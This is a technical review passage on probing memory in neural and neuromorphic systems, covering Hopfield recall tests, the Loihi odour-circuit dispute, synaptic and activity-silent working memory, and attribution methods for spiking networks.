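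The extra capacity needs extra storage. A pairwise weight can't represent a fourth power, so the network needs either connections that join more than two units or an explicit list of its patterns. Lee, Rhee and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Hardware-aware Hopfield Network with a Nonlinear Memristor Array* that in the exponential version the list grows with every memory. The list is much easier to inspect, since each memory has its own entry.

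Lee and colleagues kept a fixed grid of weights and sharpened the attractors by using memristors whose current is not proportional to the voltage, a property engineers usually regard as a defect. They set the weights by regression so that each pattern was approximately stable, then programmed them into a 25 × 25 array with an error of about 5.7%. The array recalled all 26 letters of the alphabet as 5 × 5 images, whereas the classical limit for 25 units is about 3.5 patterns.

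This comparison overstates what the devices contribute. The classical limit assumes Hebbian weights, and regression can store more patterns even in an ordinary network. The team also presented the 26 letters undamaged, so a circuit that copied its input would pass the test. In a better test, the team hid a 2 × 2 block of each letter, 16% of the image, and the array restored the examples shown over ten rounds. In simulations with random patterns, capacity grew as about 0.3N^1.2 for N units. That formula gives about 1,050 patterns for 900 units, but in a test with 1,000 patterns the average similarity levelled off at 0.92, below the team's threshold of 0.97. The formula may therefore overestimate capacity at that size.

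### How to test recall

A recall test measures how much damage a network can repair. The investigator switches off learning, so that testing doesn't alter the memory, and first starts the network from each undamaged pattern to check that it stays there. The next runs start from increasingly damaged cues. For the eight-unit network, the exact results are as follows, if every choice of flipped units and every update order is equally likely:

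| Units of A flipped | Overlap of cue with A | Chance of recalling A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 43% |
| 4 | 0 | 13% |

The order of updates can determine which memory the network recalls. Flipping units 1 and 2 of A produces a cue that is equally close to A and to the mirror image of B. The network recalls A if unit 1 or 2 updates before units 7 and 8, and the mirror image of B otherwise. If all units update at once, as they might on a chip with a common time step, units 1, 2, 7 and 8 flip back and forth forever. A test of settling time therefore needs a time limit and a check for cycles.

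The kind of damage to the cue also matters. *Spiking representation learning for associative memories* describes separate tests on handwritten digits for completing a pattern, choosing between rival patterns and resisting distortion.

Overlap can be misleading when few units are active. If a pattern has 40 active units out of 400, a silent network matches it on 90% of the units. The silent network scores zero if the measure is instead the number of units active in both patterns divided by the number active in at least one.

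Investigators can look for false memories, which are attractors that nobody stored, by starting the network from random states and comparing each final state with every stored pattern. Hopfield did this with 30 units and five patterns. About 85% of runs ended in assigned memories, 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning and 5% very near an assigned memory. He counted mirror images as assigned, so probably only about half of the 85% ended in patterns he had stored.

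Some false memories are blends of stored patterns. In a blend of three random patterns, each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. The blend agrees with each pattern on about 75% of its units, an overlap of 0.5, and all three patterns pull the network towards it. In a large network with few stored patterns, this blend is stable.

Random starts can miss attractors with small basins. Even among Hopfield's assigned memories, the most common was about 20 times as likely to appear as the rarest. A false memory that attracts 1% of random starts has a 5% chance of being missed in 300 runs. *Quantitative Attractor Analysis of High-Capacity Kernel Hopfield Networks* (2025) reports almost no false memories in networks with trained weights "under typical noise conditions", but unusual cues might still produce rare ones.

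### Memories made of spike times

Hopfield's units represent average firing rates. Frady and Sommer designed a network that stores spike times instead (*Robust computation with rhythmic spike patterns*, 2019). Each active neuron fires once in every 200-millisecond cycle, and a memory specifies which neurons fire and when.

The connections store these times as delays. If neuron 1 fires at 50 ms and neuron 2 at 100 ms, a spike from neuron 1 should reach neuron 2 after 50 ms, or after 250 ms, one full cycle later. Each arriving spike causes a current that rises and falls once per cycle. When the spikes fit a stored pattern, these currents peak together and make the neuron fire at the right time; otherwise they largely cancel.

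In a simulation without explicit spikes, 400 units stored 100 patterns, with 10% of the units active in each. The classical limit for 400 units is about 55 patterns. Sparse patterns are easier to store, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the network also stored more information per synapse than a dense one. The network recovered a whole memory from part of one, and when given a mixture of three memories, it settled on one within a few steps. A simulated version with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons also stored more patterns than a Hopfield network, but fewer than the best non-spiking version.

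Memories overlap less in this network than in the eight-unit example. A given pair of neurons is active together in about 1% of patterns, so with 100 patterns, about 37% of connections carry a trace of exactly one memory and a similar share carry none. When two memories share a connection equally but need delays 50 ms apart, the stored delay is halfway between the two delays.

The firing threshold helps determine which false memories exist. Frady and Sommer made the threshold rise with the network's total activity, so that memories compete. With a fixed threshold and few stored patterns, blends of memories also become stable. The two versions have the same weights and delays, so comparing only those would not reveal the difference. Even with the rising threshold, most wrong recalls were blends.

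Timing also affects how to score a recall. In *Associative memory of phase-coded spatiotemporal patterns in leaky Integrate and Fire networks*, Scarpetta and Giacco (2012) stored phase patterns in a network with a spike-timing learning rule. They found that the network could replay the patterns at different speeds while keeping the neurons' relative phases. Such a replay would fail a test that compares absolute spike times.

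### The odour circuit on Loihi

Imam and Cleland (2019), in *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, put a spike-timing associative memory on Intel's first Loihi chip. They call it a variant of a Hopfield network, although its design follows the part of the mammalian brain that first processes smells. Its input was a set of recordings from 72 gas sensors in a wind tunnel. Each sensor drives one main neuron, and a stronger reading makes that neuron spike earlier in a cycle with 16 possible spike times.

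Inhibitory neurons store the memory. During training, each learns to respond to a particular combination of spikes and to delay one main neuron's spike until the right moment. During recall, a damaged odour activates some of these inhibitory neurons, which shift the main neurons' spikes closer to the learned pattern. The improved pattern activates more of the right inhibitory neurons in the next cycle, and so on for five cycles.

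The circuit learned ten odours from one sample each. Imam and Cleland then tested it by replacing 60% of the sensor readings with random values. They counted an odour as recognized if the circuit's output and the learned pattern shared more than 75% of all the distinct spikes in the two. For example, two patterns of 36 spikes each would have to share at least 31. The circuit recognized all ten odours, and each recall took 2.75 milliseconds and used 0.43 millijoules.

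Learning a new odour didn't erase earlier ones, because the network gained 360 new inhibitory neurons for each odour and the neurons that had finished learning no longer changed. This also makes the memories easier to locate than in a classical Hopfield network, since anyone who knows the training order can tell which neurons were added for each odour. The drawback is that the network grows with every odour it learns.

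In a harder test, Imam and Cleland replaced 90% of the readings. To imitate an expectation, they also made some of the inhibitory neurons for the correct odour easier to activate, which greatly improved recognition. The expectation was always correct, so the test doesn't show how often a wrong one would cause a false recall.

In 2024, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker re-ran the published code and found that most of the tests used the same sensor reading for training and testing (*Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*). The test sample had 60% of its values replaced, but the other 40% were identical to the training sample. When they took both samples from before the gas entered the tunnel, the circuit "recognized" toluene just as well. An associative memory restores whatever pattern it has stored, so the original test could not show that the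 circuit recognized an odour.

The data were also flawed because the sensors drift over time and the experimenters had recorded each gas in separate batches over nine months, so a sensor's resting level could be used to tell which gas came next. Dennler and colleagues trained the circuit on one recording of a gas and tested it on another. It failed when they replaced 60% of the readings, and after they subtracted the sensors' resting levels, it failed even on undamaged readings. They also found that a simple lookup, which picks the stored sample with the most values identical to the input's, did at least as well as the circuit on the original task.

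Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024), replying to Dennler and colleagues, accepted that the circuit doesn't recognize a separate release of the same gas. They attributed this to large differences in the concentration reaching each sensor, which they had designed other circuitry to handle. They said the original study was about repairing damaged signals. They also criticized the lookup for being unable to reject unknown odours. It accepted all 100 random inputs as known odours, while their circuit rejected 99. Adding 1 to every value of a stored sample made the lookup fail on all ten odours.

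The first objection to the lookup is easily met by requiring a minimum number of matches. If random values are spread evenly over 16 levels, a random input matches a stored sample on only four or five of the 72 values, while a cue with 60% of its values replaced still matches on more than 30. The second objection is stronger, because real sensor readings shift slightly all the time. The circuit can repair stored readings quickly and with little energy, but Imam and Cleland have not shown that it can recognize odours in practice.

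The dispute suggests that any recall test should use separate recordings for training and testing, include a run on input that contains no signal, and compare the network with a simple lookup that can also reject a cue.

### Whether brains recall this way

People and animals recall memories from partial cues, but the evidence that their brains do so by settling into attractors is indirect. In 2002, Kazu Nakazawa and colleagues disabled a receptor needed to strengthen synapses in CA3, a part of the mouse hippocampus whose neurons connect heavily to one another. The mice could find a hidden platform in a pool when all the usual landmarks were present, but did poorly when most were missing. This suggests that synaptic changes in CA3 help to complete memories, though it doesn't show that CA3 activity settles into a stored pattern.

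Recordings from rats come closer to a direct test. If a box changes gradually from a square to a circle, an attractor network with one memory for each shape should switch abruptly from one pattern to the other. Two groups tried this in 2005. One found an abrupt switch in the hippocampus and the other a gradual change, possibly because they had trained their rats differently. Experiments that reactivate memory cells with light don't settle the question either, because they leave the network little of the pattern to complete.

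Hopfield's proof also requires symmetric connections, but a real synapse from one neuron to another need not be matched by an equal one in the other direction. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random, asymmetric weights and found that most runs still reached a stable state, while a few cycled or wandered among similar states. Attractor-like recall can therefore occur without symmetry, but it is no longer guaranteed. Frady and Sommer's network requires synapses to tune their delays in a particular way, and they found no compelling evidence that real synapses can do this.

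Newer theory makes the models more realistic and easier to test. *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks* (2025) reports that, under learning rules inferred from neural data, overlaps with other memories can raise capacity by reducing the average input to neurons and making activity sparser. *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks* (2025) predicts that a network can reliably recall either all its stored memories or none, depending on the properties of the patterns and the neurons. Experimenters could look for those properties in recordings from brain areas thought to store memories.

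## Finding short-term memory, including memory that leaves no activity

A network's lasting weights determine which attractors it has, but not which item it is holding at a given moment. To compare two sounds or follow a moving object, a system has to keep recent information for a short time and then discard it. Psychologists call this ability working memory. Some mechanisms keep neurons firing, while others hold the information in variables that change more slowly, so that it persists while the neurons are silent and a record of spikes alone misses it.

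### Ways to hold information for seconds

In sustained firing, a group of neurons excites itself through feedback connections and stays active after the input ends. This self-sustaining activity is an attractor, and the active group identifies the stored item. *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity* describes the classic evidence: neurons in the prefrontal cortex fire selectively during the delay between a stimulus and the response to it, and interrupting this activity causes a wrong response. Single cells can also keep themselves firing, as *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory* reports, so a memory might survive the loss of the feedback connections. Sustained firing is the easiest mechanism to detect, because one decoder can often read the item from the spikes throughout the delay.

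A neuron can hold information in its membrane potential if the potential leaks slowly. With steps of one millisecond, the neuron has to retain 99.93% of its potential at each step (b = 0.9993) to keep half of an input for a second. But it also adds up most of what arrives within that second, and its next spike erases the total. *A Long Short-Term Memory for AI Applications in Spike-based Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021) puts the memory of ordinary neurons on Intel's Loihi chip at about 100 milliseconds at most, even with feedback connections.

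Feedback can also keep a gradually fading trace of each input. *Real-time Computing Without Stable States* (Maass, Natschlaeger and Markram, 2002) proposed the liquid state machine, a network of spiking neurons with many feedback connections, not designed for a particular task. Each input sets off activity that spreads and changes for a while, much as ripples show where a stone fell into water. Programmers train only a readout, which can be as simple as a weighted sum of the activity at each moment. The network never has to settle into a stable state.

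A decoder can miss a memory when the activity that carries it moves from neuron to neuron. Suppose input A makes neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 fire in turn, 10 milliseconds apart, and input B does the same with neurons 5 to 8. A decoder trained on the first spikes learns to compare neurons 1 and 5. Twenty milliseconds later both are silent and the decoder fails, although neurons 3 and 7 still separate the inputs perfectly. An investigator should therefore train a separate decoder for each moment and test each one at the other moments too.

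Thresholds that rise after each spike can hold information much longer. Salaj, Subramoney and colleagues (2021), in *Spike frequency adaptation supports network computations on temporally dispersed information*, used this rule:

A(t) = v + βa(t)

a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)z(t)

A is the neuron's firing threshold, and v is the threshold's resting value. z is 1 if the neuron spikes and 0 otherwise, β scales how much spiking raises the threshold, and ρ = e^(−1/τ) sets how slowly that increase fades, with τ measured in one-millisecond steps. Suppose one of two neurons fires when an item arrives. A later recall signal excites both equally, but the neuron that fired earlier has a higher threshold and fires less, so its weaker response identifies the item. Salaj and colleagues call this "negative imprinting".

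In their simulation, 500 such neurons stored 20 bits at once and recalled them with over 99% accuracy after delays of 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. The researchers could not decode the bits from the firing between storage and recall. A decoder trained on the firing during storage also failed during recall, as one would expect if the neurons that fire most during storage fire least during recall.

They also trained networks of 60 neurons to store a single bit, for which guessing gives 50%:

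| Time constant of the threshold | 0.2 s average delay | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s | 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 96.7% | 51% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| 0.2 s | 99.9% | 73.6% | 58% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 s | 99.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 92.2% | 75.2% |
| 8 s | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

A threshold with a time constant of two seconds keeps only 2% of its rise after eight seconds, yet the network still recalled the bit 92.2% of the time. Either the readout could use very small differences, or firing during the delay raised the threshold again. An investigator therefore shouldn't rule out a variable just because it fades faster than the memory does.

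Loihi can produce a similar effect with a slow after-spike current, like the adaptation current on BrainScaleS-2. *A Long Short-Term Memory for AI Applications in Spike-based Neuromorphic Hardware* explains that this current comes from the voltage of a second compartment of the neuron. Someone who reads only the main compartment's voltage could miss the memory.

In newer hardware, the memory may be a physical quantity that the system never stores as a number. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like working memory signatures emerge from intrinsically plastic artificial neurons*, built neurons from magnetic tunnel junctions, tiny devices that switch with a probability that depends on the voltage. Each pulse warms the device, and its temperature acts as the memory because a warmer device is more likely to switch next time. A 500-nanosecond pulse raised the switching probability from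 9.5% to 27.4%, and after 200 nanoseconds of cooling the probability had fallen to 16.3%.

### The synaptic theory of working memory

In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that temporary changes in synapses can hold an item while the neurons are silent. In their theory, a spike changes the synapse it passes through in two ways. Calcium enters the end of the sending neuron and makes the next spike release more of the chemical transmitter (facilitation). The spike also uses up some of the transmitter (depression). Some brain-inspired language models also use temporary changes in synapses.

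*The synaptic correlates of serial position effects in sequential working memory* describes a version of the model based on firing rates. With u returning to a resting value U, as in the original theory, the equations are:

du/dt = (U − u)/τF + U(1 − u)r

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τD − uxr

Here u is the fraction of the available transmitter that a spike releases, x is the fraction available, and r is the sending neuron's firing rate. τF and τD are the time constants of facilitation and depression. The effect of a spike on the receiving neuron is wux, where w is the lasting weight.

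Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks used U = 0.2, τF = 1.5 seconds and τD = 0.2 seconds. Each spike raises u by a fifth of its distance from 1, so six spikes in quick succession take it from 0.2 to about 0.8. When the firing stops, r is zero and u decays:

u(t) = U + (u₀ − U)e^(−t/τF)

With u₀ = 0.8, this gives 0.2 + 0.6e^(−1/1.5), or about 0.51, after one second and 0.22 after five. If the spikes have also used up almost all the transmitter, the synapse changes as follows:

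| Time since the last spike | u | x | Strength (ux) | Compared with rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 s | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 2.9 times |
| 1 s | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.5 times |
| 5 s | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.1 times |

The synapse is useless immediately after the burst, but the transmitter recovers much faster than the facilitation fades. So for a few seconds, the neurons that held the item have stronger connections than the rest, even if none of them fires.

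Suppose that groups A and B have the same weights and that only A has recently fired. One second later, a neutral pulse makes one neuron in each group spike and gives every other neuron an input of 0.6. If w = 1 and the threshold is 1, the spike adds 0.50 to the other neurons in A, which reach 1.10 and fire. It adds only 0.20 to those in B, which reach 0.80 and do not fire. The response to the pulse therefore depends on the stored item, even though the groups' spiking did not differ just before the pulse.

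The pulse must have the right strength. After one second, any input between about 0.50 and 0.80 makes A fire but not B. After five seconds, the range is only 0.78 to 0.80, and noise on an analog chip could easily hide the difference. The spikes that reveal the item also renew it, because they raise u again. In the theory, a network can keep an item indefinitely by renewing it with short, regular bursts.

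Facilitation and depression depend only on the sending neuron's spikes, so if all of a neuron's synapses have the same U and time constants, one u and one x describe them all. A network with a million neurons and a billion synapses then needs only two million values, or 4 megabytes at two bytes each. These values show which neurons fired recently, while the lasting weights show which neurons form a group.

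Synapses may store when items arrived as well as which items they were. According to *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, Mongillo and Tsodyks have extended the theory to include augmentation, a slower process that records arrival times. They predict that disrupting augmentation would impair memory for the order and timing of items but spare memory for the items themselves. Testing only which items a network holds would therefore miss what it stores about their order and timing.

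### The pulse test in people

Neuroscientists can't yet measure the strengths of the relevant synapses while a person remembers something, so they apply a pulse and record the brain's response. Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) compare this method to sonar in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*. They showed people a bright, neutral image during a memory delay and recorded the response through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The image was the same on every trial, so if a decoder can read the remembered item from the response, the brain's state must have depended on the item.

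In the first experiment, 30 people saw two striped patterns at different angles, then a cue showing which one they would be tested on. The response to the pulse revealed the angle of the cued pattern but not the angle of the other, which people could now forget.

In the second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patterns and knew which one the researchers would test first. Before the pulse, the decoder could read that pattern, but its accuracy for the other had fallen to chance. After the pulse, it could read both. A second pulse, after the first test, revealed only the pattern people still needed. People also tended to answer more accurately on trials where the decoder could read the pattern about to be tested more clearly.

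A decoder trained while people were looking at the patterns failed on the response to the pulse, which suggests that the pulse did not bring back the original activity. In a third experiment, with 20 people, Wolff and colleagues found no sign that the pulse changed memory performance.

Passive decay does not easily explain the rapid loss of the unneeded pattern. The pulse came 1.9 seconds after the patterns disappeared. With Mongillo's time constant of 1.5 seconds, facilitation would still have been at 28% of its initial rise by then, whether or not the person needed the pattern. Either attention had renewed the trace of the needed pattern, or some other process had erased the trace of the unneeded one.

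### Silent, weak or intermittent activity

If an item can't be decoded before the pulse, its activity may just have been too weak to detect. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, reanalysed Wolff's recordings and decoded the unattended pattern before the pulse from alpha power, the strength of a brain rhythm of about 10 cycles per second. In the sessions with the clearest signals, they could also decode it from the voltages Wolff's team had used.

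Barbosa and colleagues propose that a pulse could make an active memory easier to decode by reducing random variation between trials or by temporarily strengthening a weak attractor. Their simulation of silent synaptic memory predicted more variation after a pulse, because weak traces would reactivate on only some trials. In the recordings, variation fell, as it did in their simulation of an active memory.

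Magnetic pulses applied to the brain had the opposite effect, increasing variation. Unlike the visual pulses, they also affect memory performance. Both findings fit silent storage, though small differences in the magnetic coil's position could also have increased the variation. In a 2022 correction, Barbosa and colleagues withdrew a comparison that had seemed to show that pulses worked only in sessions with active memories, but the finding from alpha power did not depend on that comparison.

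Later studies have weakened the objection without settling the matter. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* repeated the pulse test with colours, using a preregistered analysis plan. The pulse revealed the uncued colour, but alpha power carried no sustained trace of it. *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* argues that this rhythm reflects attention rather than storage. But EEG combines the activity of very large numbers of neurons, so failing to find a memory in it can't prove that the neurons were silent. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* considers whether people instead move unattended items into long-term memory.

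Recordings from individual neurons give more direct evidence. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded hundreds of prefrontal neurons at a time while monkeys remembered a location. When averaged over many trials, the neurons' activity seemed to carry the location throughout the delay. On single trials, this signal alternated between "On" periods, averaging 192 milliseconds, and "Off" periods, averaging 146 milliseconds. During Off periods, firing returned to its background level, and a decoder could recover almost nothing about the location from it.

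Panichello and colleagues found that during Off periods, the pattern of functional connections between neurons still depended on the location. They inferred these connections from pairs of neurons that tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of each other, so the evidence of synaptic change is indirect. Facilitation could easily last through such gaps, since with a time constant of 1.5 seconds it loses only about 9% of its rise in 146 milliseconds. Firing still seems to matter, because *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* cites evidence that errors are more likely on trials with weaker sustained activity. Facilitation and sustained firing may well work together.

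### A procedure for a chip

On a digital chip, an investigator can often read the slow variables, change one kind at a time and restart from the same snapshot. Chips differ in how many of these variables are accessible.

1. **Choose a task that needs the memory.** Present item A or B, follow both with identical input, and require different outputs at the end. On a standard gesture benchmark, Liu and colleagues' network scored 99.65%, and replacing the heat-sensitive neurons with ordinary leaky ones still left it at 97.57%. They then added every gesture played backwards as a separate category. The network scored 99.31% on this version, but only about 50% without its heat memory.
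2. **Measure how long the memory lasts.** Lengthen the delay until accuracy falls to chance. The result helps to identify likely variables, but as the threshold experiments show, a memory can outlast the time constant of the variable that holds it.
3. **Read the slow variables.** Pause many runs in the middle of the delay and take snapshots. Train separate decoders on recent spikes, membrane potentials, thresholds, after-spike currents, synaptic variables and spikes in transit. Lammers's networks with learned delays show why the last of these matters. Check single runs as well as averages, which can hide gaps in the activity.
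4. **Send a pulse if some variables can't be read.** Use several strengths, and compare the decoder's accuracy with runs that had no pulse. Apply equally sensitive decoders to the activity before the pulse, since a weak signal there would undermine the claim that the memory was silent. Restore the snapshot afterwards, because the pulse may have renewed or erased the item.
5. **Reset each kind of variable in turn.** Start every test from the same snapshot, change one kind of variable and let the run continue to its output.

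The resets show which of the decoded variables the network actually uses:

| Variables reset during the delay | Likely mechanism if the item is lost |
|---|---|
| Membrane potentials and spikes in transit | Sustained firing, echoes, slow leak or long delays |
| Moving thresholds and after-spike currents | Adaptation |
| Facilitation and depression (u and x) | Temporary synaptic change |
| Weights, returned to their values before the trial | Fast learning on the chip |

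*Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (Masse, 2019) describes a test of this kind on simulated networks with synapses whose strength changes temporarily. Twenty networks learned to report whether two directions of motion, one second apart, were the same. At the end of the delay, a decoder could read the first direction perfectly from the synapses of every network, but in 15 networks it did no better than chance when reading the neurons' activity.

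The next step was to exchange either the activity or the synaptic values between trials just before the second stimulus. In 14 of those 15 networks, exchanging the activity had no significant effect, but exchanging the synaptic values reduced performance to chance, so the memory was in the synapses. When the task required the second direction to be 90 degrees clockwise from the first, all 20 networks relied on both activity and synapses. A result from one task may therefore not apply to another, even on the same chip.

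Exchanging threshold values between trials keeps the network within its normal range, whereas returning every threshold to its resting value may make the whole network fire too much and fail for reasons unrelated to the memory. If values from a trial with item B make the network output "B" on a trial with item A, they evidently encode the item itself.

A reset can also miss a memory that the network stores in two places. If thresholds and synapses each hold enough information for the right answer, resetting only one leaves performance unchanged. The investigator should then reset both together, and also try resetting every variable except one. The investigator should also repeat the tests at several points in the delay, because an item may be held first in firing, then in the synapses, and again in firing just before the response.

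Physical traces such as heat are harder to reset. An investigator can't directly set the temperature of a magnetic tunnel junction, and while it cools, other short-lived variables fade too. A simulation calibrated on the device can switch off the effect of heat alone, but the result applies to the chip only if the simulation closely reproduces the chip's behaviour.

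## Tracing an output back to inputs, spikes and groups of neurons

Resetting a variable can show that a network needs it, but investigators often have to explain a single answer, such as why the network labelled a photograph a cat. Attribution scores each input, spike or neuron by how much it contributed to that answer. Ablation means switching off part of the system to see what changes. Both methods are standard for ordinary networks, but spikes make them harder to apply.

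### Why spikes are hard to score

Most attribution methods use the gradient, which measures how much a very small change in an input changes the output. As in training, the spiking threshold can make the gradient uninformative. In the earlier example, four inputs of 0.3 bring a leaky neuron to 1.03 and make it spike. Lowering any one of them by 0.01 leaves the potential above the threshold of 1, so the gradient is zero for every input, even though removing any one of them would prevent that spike.

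Surrogate gradients do give non-zero scores, but these describe the smooth curve instead of the real threshold. Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026), in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*, measured the resulting error for integrated gradients, a standard method that gradually turns a blank input into the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. In a network of smooth units, the scores sum to the total change in the output. In a spiking transformer that classified small photographs, the sum differed from the total change by a median of 24%.

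Delays cause another problem. The input at step 1 helps produce a spike at step 4, so a method that compares each spike only with the input at the same step would attribute the spike to the last input and miss the three earlier ones.

An output can also depend on the absence of a spike. Suppose an output neuron with a threshold of 1 receives 1.2 when an excitatory neuron spikes and −0.5 when an inhibitory one does. It fires only if the inhibitory neuron stays silent. A method that scores only spikes would attribute the output entirely to the excitatory neuron.

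### What ablation can show

Ablation needs no gradient, but its scores can be too high or too low. In the four-input example, removing any one input prevents the spike, so each input gets full credit and the scores add up to four for a single spike. Redundancy makes the scores too low. If two neurons each add 1.2 to an output neuron with a threshold of 1, the output neuron still spikes when either one is removed, so both score zero.

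Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid both errors. A part's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Each of the four inputs then scores a quarter, and each redundant neuron scores a half. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of parts, so programmers usually average over a sample of them.

Silencing a neuron also reduces the total input to later layers, which may then fail for lack of activity. In *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023) found that deleting 20% of the spikes inside a network considerably reduced its accuracy. A fair control is therefore to remove the same number of spikes from other neurons. Another way to avoid the problem is to swap the spikes the neuron fires for one input with those it fires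 for another, as in the tests of short-term memory.

### Scores from spike times

Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, avoided gradients. Their Spike Activation Map assumes that spikes close together matter most, because they are more likely to push the next neuron over its threshold. It works on convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters across the image and produces one grid of spikes per filter. At each time step, the method has four stages:

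1. Give each of a neuron's earlier spikes a score of e^(−γd), where d is the number of steps since that spike and γ sets how quickly old spikes lose importance.
2. Add up the neuron's scores.
3. Keep the total if the neuron spikes at the current step, and set it to zero otherwise.
4. Add the totals of all filters at each position to make a heatmap of the image.

With γ = 0.5, a neuron that spikes at step 10 scores 0.97 if its earlier spikes came at steps 8 and 9, but 0.10 if they came at steps 2 and 5.

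Kim and Panda tested the method on an 11-layer network and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. In one example, the map for an early layer highlighted a lion's eyes and nose, and the map for a later layer highlighted its whole face. To measure accuracy, they compared their maps with those from Grad-CAM, a gradient method, run on an ordinary network, and counted only the time step with the closest match. A good match shows that the two methods highlight similar regions, but the spiking network may not have relied on those regions.

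The match was better for a network trained with surrogate gradients than for one converted from an ordinary network, and Kim and Panda concluded that surrogate training makes networks easier to interpret. But a converted network copies its weights from the ordinary one, so the two probably rely on similar regions. The poorer match may instead mean that the method works badly when neurons fire at steady rates.

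The Spike Activation Map doesn't use the weights leading to later layers or the class. As a result, it highlights rapid firing even where that firing doesn't affect later layers, and it gives the same map for "lion" as for any other label. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) introduced Temporal Spike Attribution, which uses both the weights and the class. It starts with the same fading score but sets γ to match the neuron's own leak. It then multiplies the score by the connection's weight, repeats this for each layer up to the output, and multiplies the result by the probability that the network gives to the class.

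One version also scores inputs that don't spike. It counts each time step without a spike as −1/B of a spike, where B is the size of the preceding layer. Suppose B is ten and the network gives a class a probability of 0.8. A sensor with a weight of 0.5 that has just spiked scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A silent sensor with a weight of −0.5 scores −0.1 × −0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, which counts slightly in favour of the class because a spike from that sensor would have counted against it.

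Nguyen and colleagues used two tasks. The first was artificial, with two on-off inputs and a separate class for each of the four combinations, so that an input being off also helped determine the answer. In the second, the network had to name a person's current activity, such as sleeping or having breakfast, from on-off sensors recorded over 35 days in two people's homes. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 93–98% on the artificial task and 50–52% on the home sensors, where always answering "sleeping" would give 9%.

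To test the explanations, the team reversed parts of the input, turning spikes into silence and silence into spikes, from the highest score down. The better the explanation, the faster accuracy should fall. These are areas under the accuracy curve, so lower is better:

| Task and network | Spike Activation Map | Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes only | With silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one layer | 0.628 | 0.404 | 0.115 |
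| Artificial, three layers | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.520 |
| Home sensors, one layer | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Home sensors, three layers | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 |

Scoring silent periods helped in every case. Part of the advantage may come from the test itself, because reversing a silent period inserts artificial spikes. Only the version that scores silence can rank these periods.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled every part of the input that had a score of zero. If those parts don't matter, shuffling them should not change the prediction. The version of the method that includes silence scored at least 0.957 out of 1 on this test. But it gives a non-zero score to most silent steps as well as to spikes, so there may have been little to shuffle.

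The method works less well in deeper networks. Most weights in these networks were smaller than 1, so scores shrink as the method multiplies them by one weight after another. Multiplying by three weights of 0.2 leaves 0.008 of the original score. Scores in the deeper networks also tended to alternate between positive and negative. Nguyen and colleagues say the method is not yet mature enough for use.

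### Scores from gradients

Bitar and colleagues adapted two gradient methods. The simpler one, SNN-Grad, counts the spikes of the winning output neuron. It then uses a surrogate gradient to estimate how that count would change if an input spike appeared or disappeared at each position and time. For a still image, it sums these estimates over time to give each pixel one score.

Their other method, SNN-IG, adapts integrated gradients. For images, the team brightened each one gradually from black, converted every intermediate image into spikes, and combined the gradients from all of them. Recordings from an event camera, which produces spikes only when something in view changes, can't be scaled gradually in this way because a spike is either present or absent. For these, the team started with an empty recording and restored time steps until it was complete.

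The starting point affects the scores. Bitar and colleagues encoded images with a time-to-first-spike code, in which a black pixel produces a spike at the earliest step. A black image therefore has a spike for every pixel, while an empty recording has none.

The image network was 63% accurate on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, and the gesture network was 81.4% accurate. SNN-Grad took about 26 milliseconds per image, SNN-IG about 1.5 seconds and the Spike Activation Map 8.4 seconds. RISE and LIME, which treat the network as a black box and repeatedly cover parts of the image, took 13 and 50 seconds respectively.

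The team removed or restored spikes in order of their scores, using 600 images that the network had classified correctly. The Spike Activation Map's order did worse than a random order, and the reverse of its order did better. On gestures, the original order did better than the reversed one. One possible reason is that each pixel of an image produces only one spike in this code, so no pixel fires rapidly.

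SNN-IG did much better. Restoring the 5% of image spikes with the highest scores brought accuracy back to about 50%. On gestures, changing fewer than 5% of the possible spike positions was enough to destroy or restore the network's preference for the winning class. But most positions in an event recording are empty, so 5% of positions may include a much larger share of the spikes. When Bitar and colleagues removed pixels instead of spikes, SNN-IG was the best of the methods that use the network's internals, but it did not beat the slow black-box methods.

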